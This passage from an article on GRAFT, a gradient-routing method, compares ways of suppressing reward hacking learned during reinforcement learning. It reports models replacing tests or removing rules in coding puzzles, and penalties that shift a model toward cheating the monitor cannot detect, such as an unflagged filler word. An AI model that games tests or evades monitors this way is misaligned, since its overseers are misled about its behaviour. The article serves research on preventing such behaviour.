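| Ordinary GRPO | Replaced tests on most attempts |
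| Penalty on flagged responses | No replaced tests, but about 26% of attempts removed a rule |
| Inoculation prompt | Less cheating, but not none |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | About 22% of attempts cheated |
| GRAFT | Almost no cheating of any kind |

Whatever its size, the penalty moved the model from the form of cheating the monitor could detect to one it couldn't. A developer who counted only flagged responses would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. This is another form of the paraphrase problem, and the first test of success would miss it unless someone counted every variant.

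With both adapters active, GRAFT's model replaced tests on up to 38% of attempts, and deleting the forget adapter removed this behaviour. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model without that adapter solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before reinforcement learning. Inoculation improved results less on these puzzles, but it matched GRAFT when only half of the training prompts allowed cheating. Two of the inventors of gradient routing took part in this comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable.

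Another experiment, closer to removing a mannerism, trained SmolLM2-135M to answer simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus, on colour questions, 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor did not detect "indeed", so with a penalty on flagged answers, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. GRAFT avoided this shift to undetected behaviour here and in five other small tasks, even though the monitor detected only some forms of the behaviour in each.

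In these small tasks, Ward and colleagues replaced the separate anchor tasks with the original ones and penalised flagged responses from the retain adapter. With a multi-token formula, that variant would bring back the pressure on "not", because the penalty would update the weights that stay in the model. The version without penalties needs related tasks on which the formula does not increase the reward, and these may be hard to find if the reward model scores the formula highly on every task.

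The researchers also tested a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using records of a stronger model's programming sessions, some of which contained cheating. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model never cheated, even under prompts designed to provoke it, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This is good evidence on the second test, though a prompt that invites cheating differs from text in which a cheat has already begun.

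For "It's not X, it's Y", the monitor could be a simple search of the finished text. It would also flag legitimate sentences such as "It's not the processor, it's the disk", but this would do less harm than a penalty would, because the retain adapter would not learn from that response instead of learning to avoid the sentence. If most of the best answers contained the formula, though, the retain adapter would fail to learn many other useful things from them.

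Because GRAFT freezes the original model, it has the same limitation as inoculation. Deleting the forget adapter removes only what that adapter learned. If the model overused the formula before reinforcement learning began, it would probably still do so afterwards, and a developer would need another method, such as training on the phrase itself.

Someone must also recognise at least part of the behaviour in advance. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to avoid labelling the training responses. The author started one adapter off in a direction associated with cheating, so that cheating responses would automatically train that adapter. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while methods with labelled examples removed nearly all of it. The author still had to construct pairs of examples to find that direction, which is possible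 only for a behaviour that someone has already noticed.
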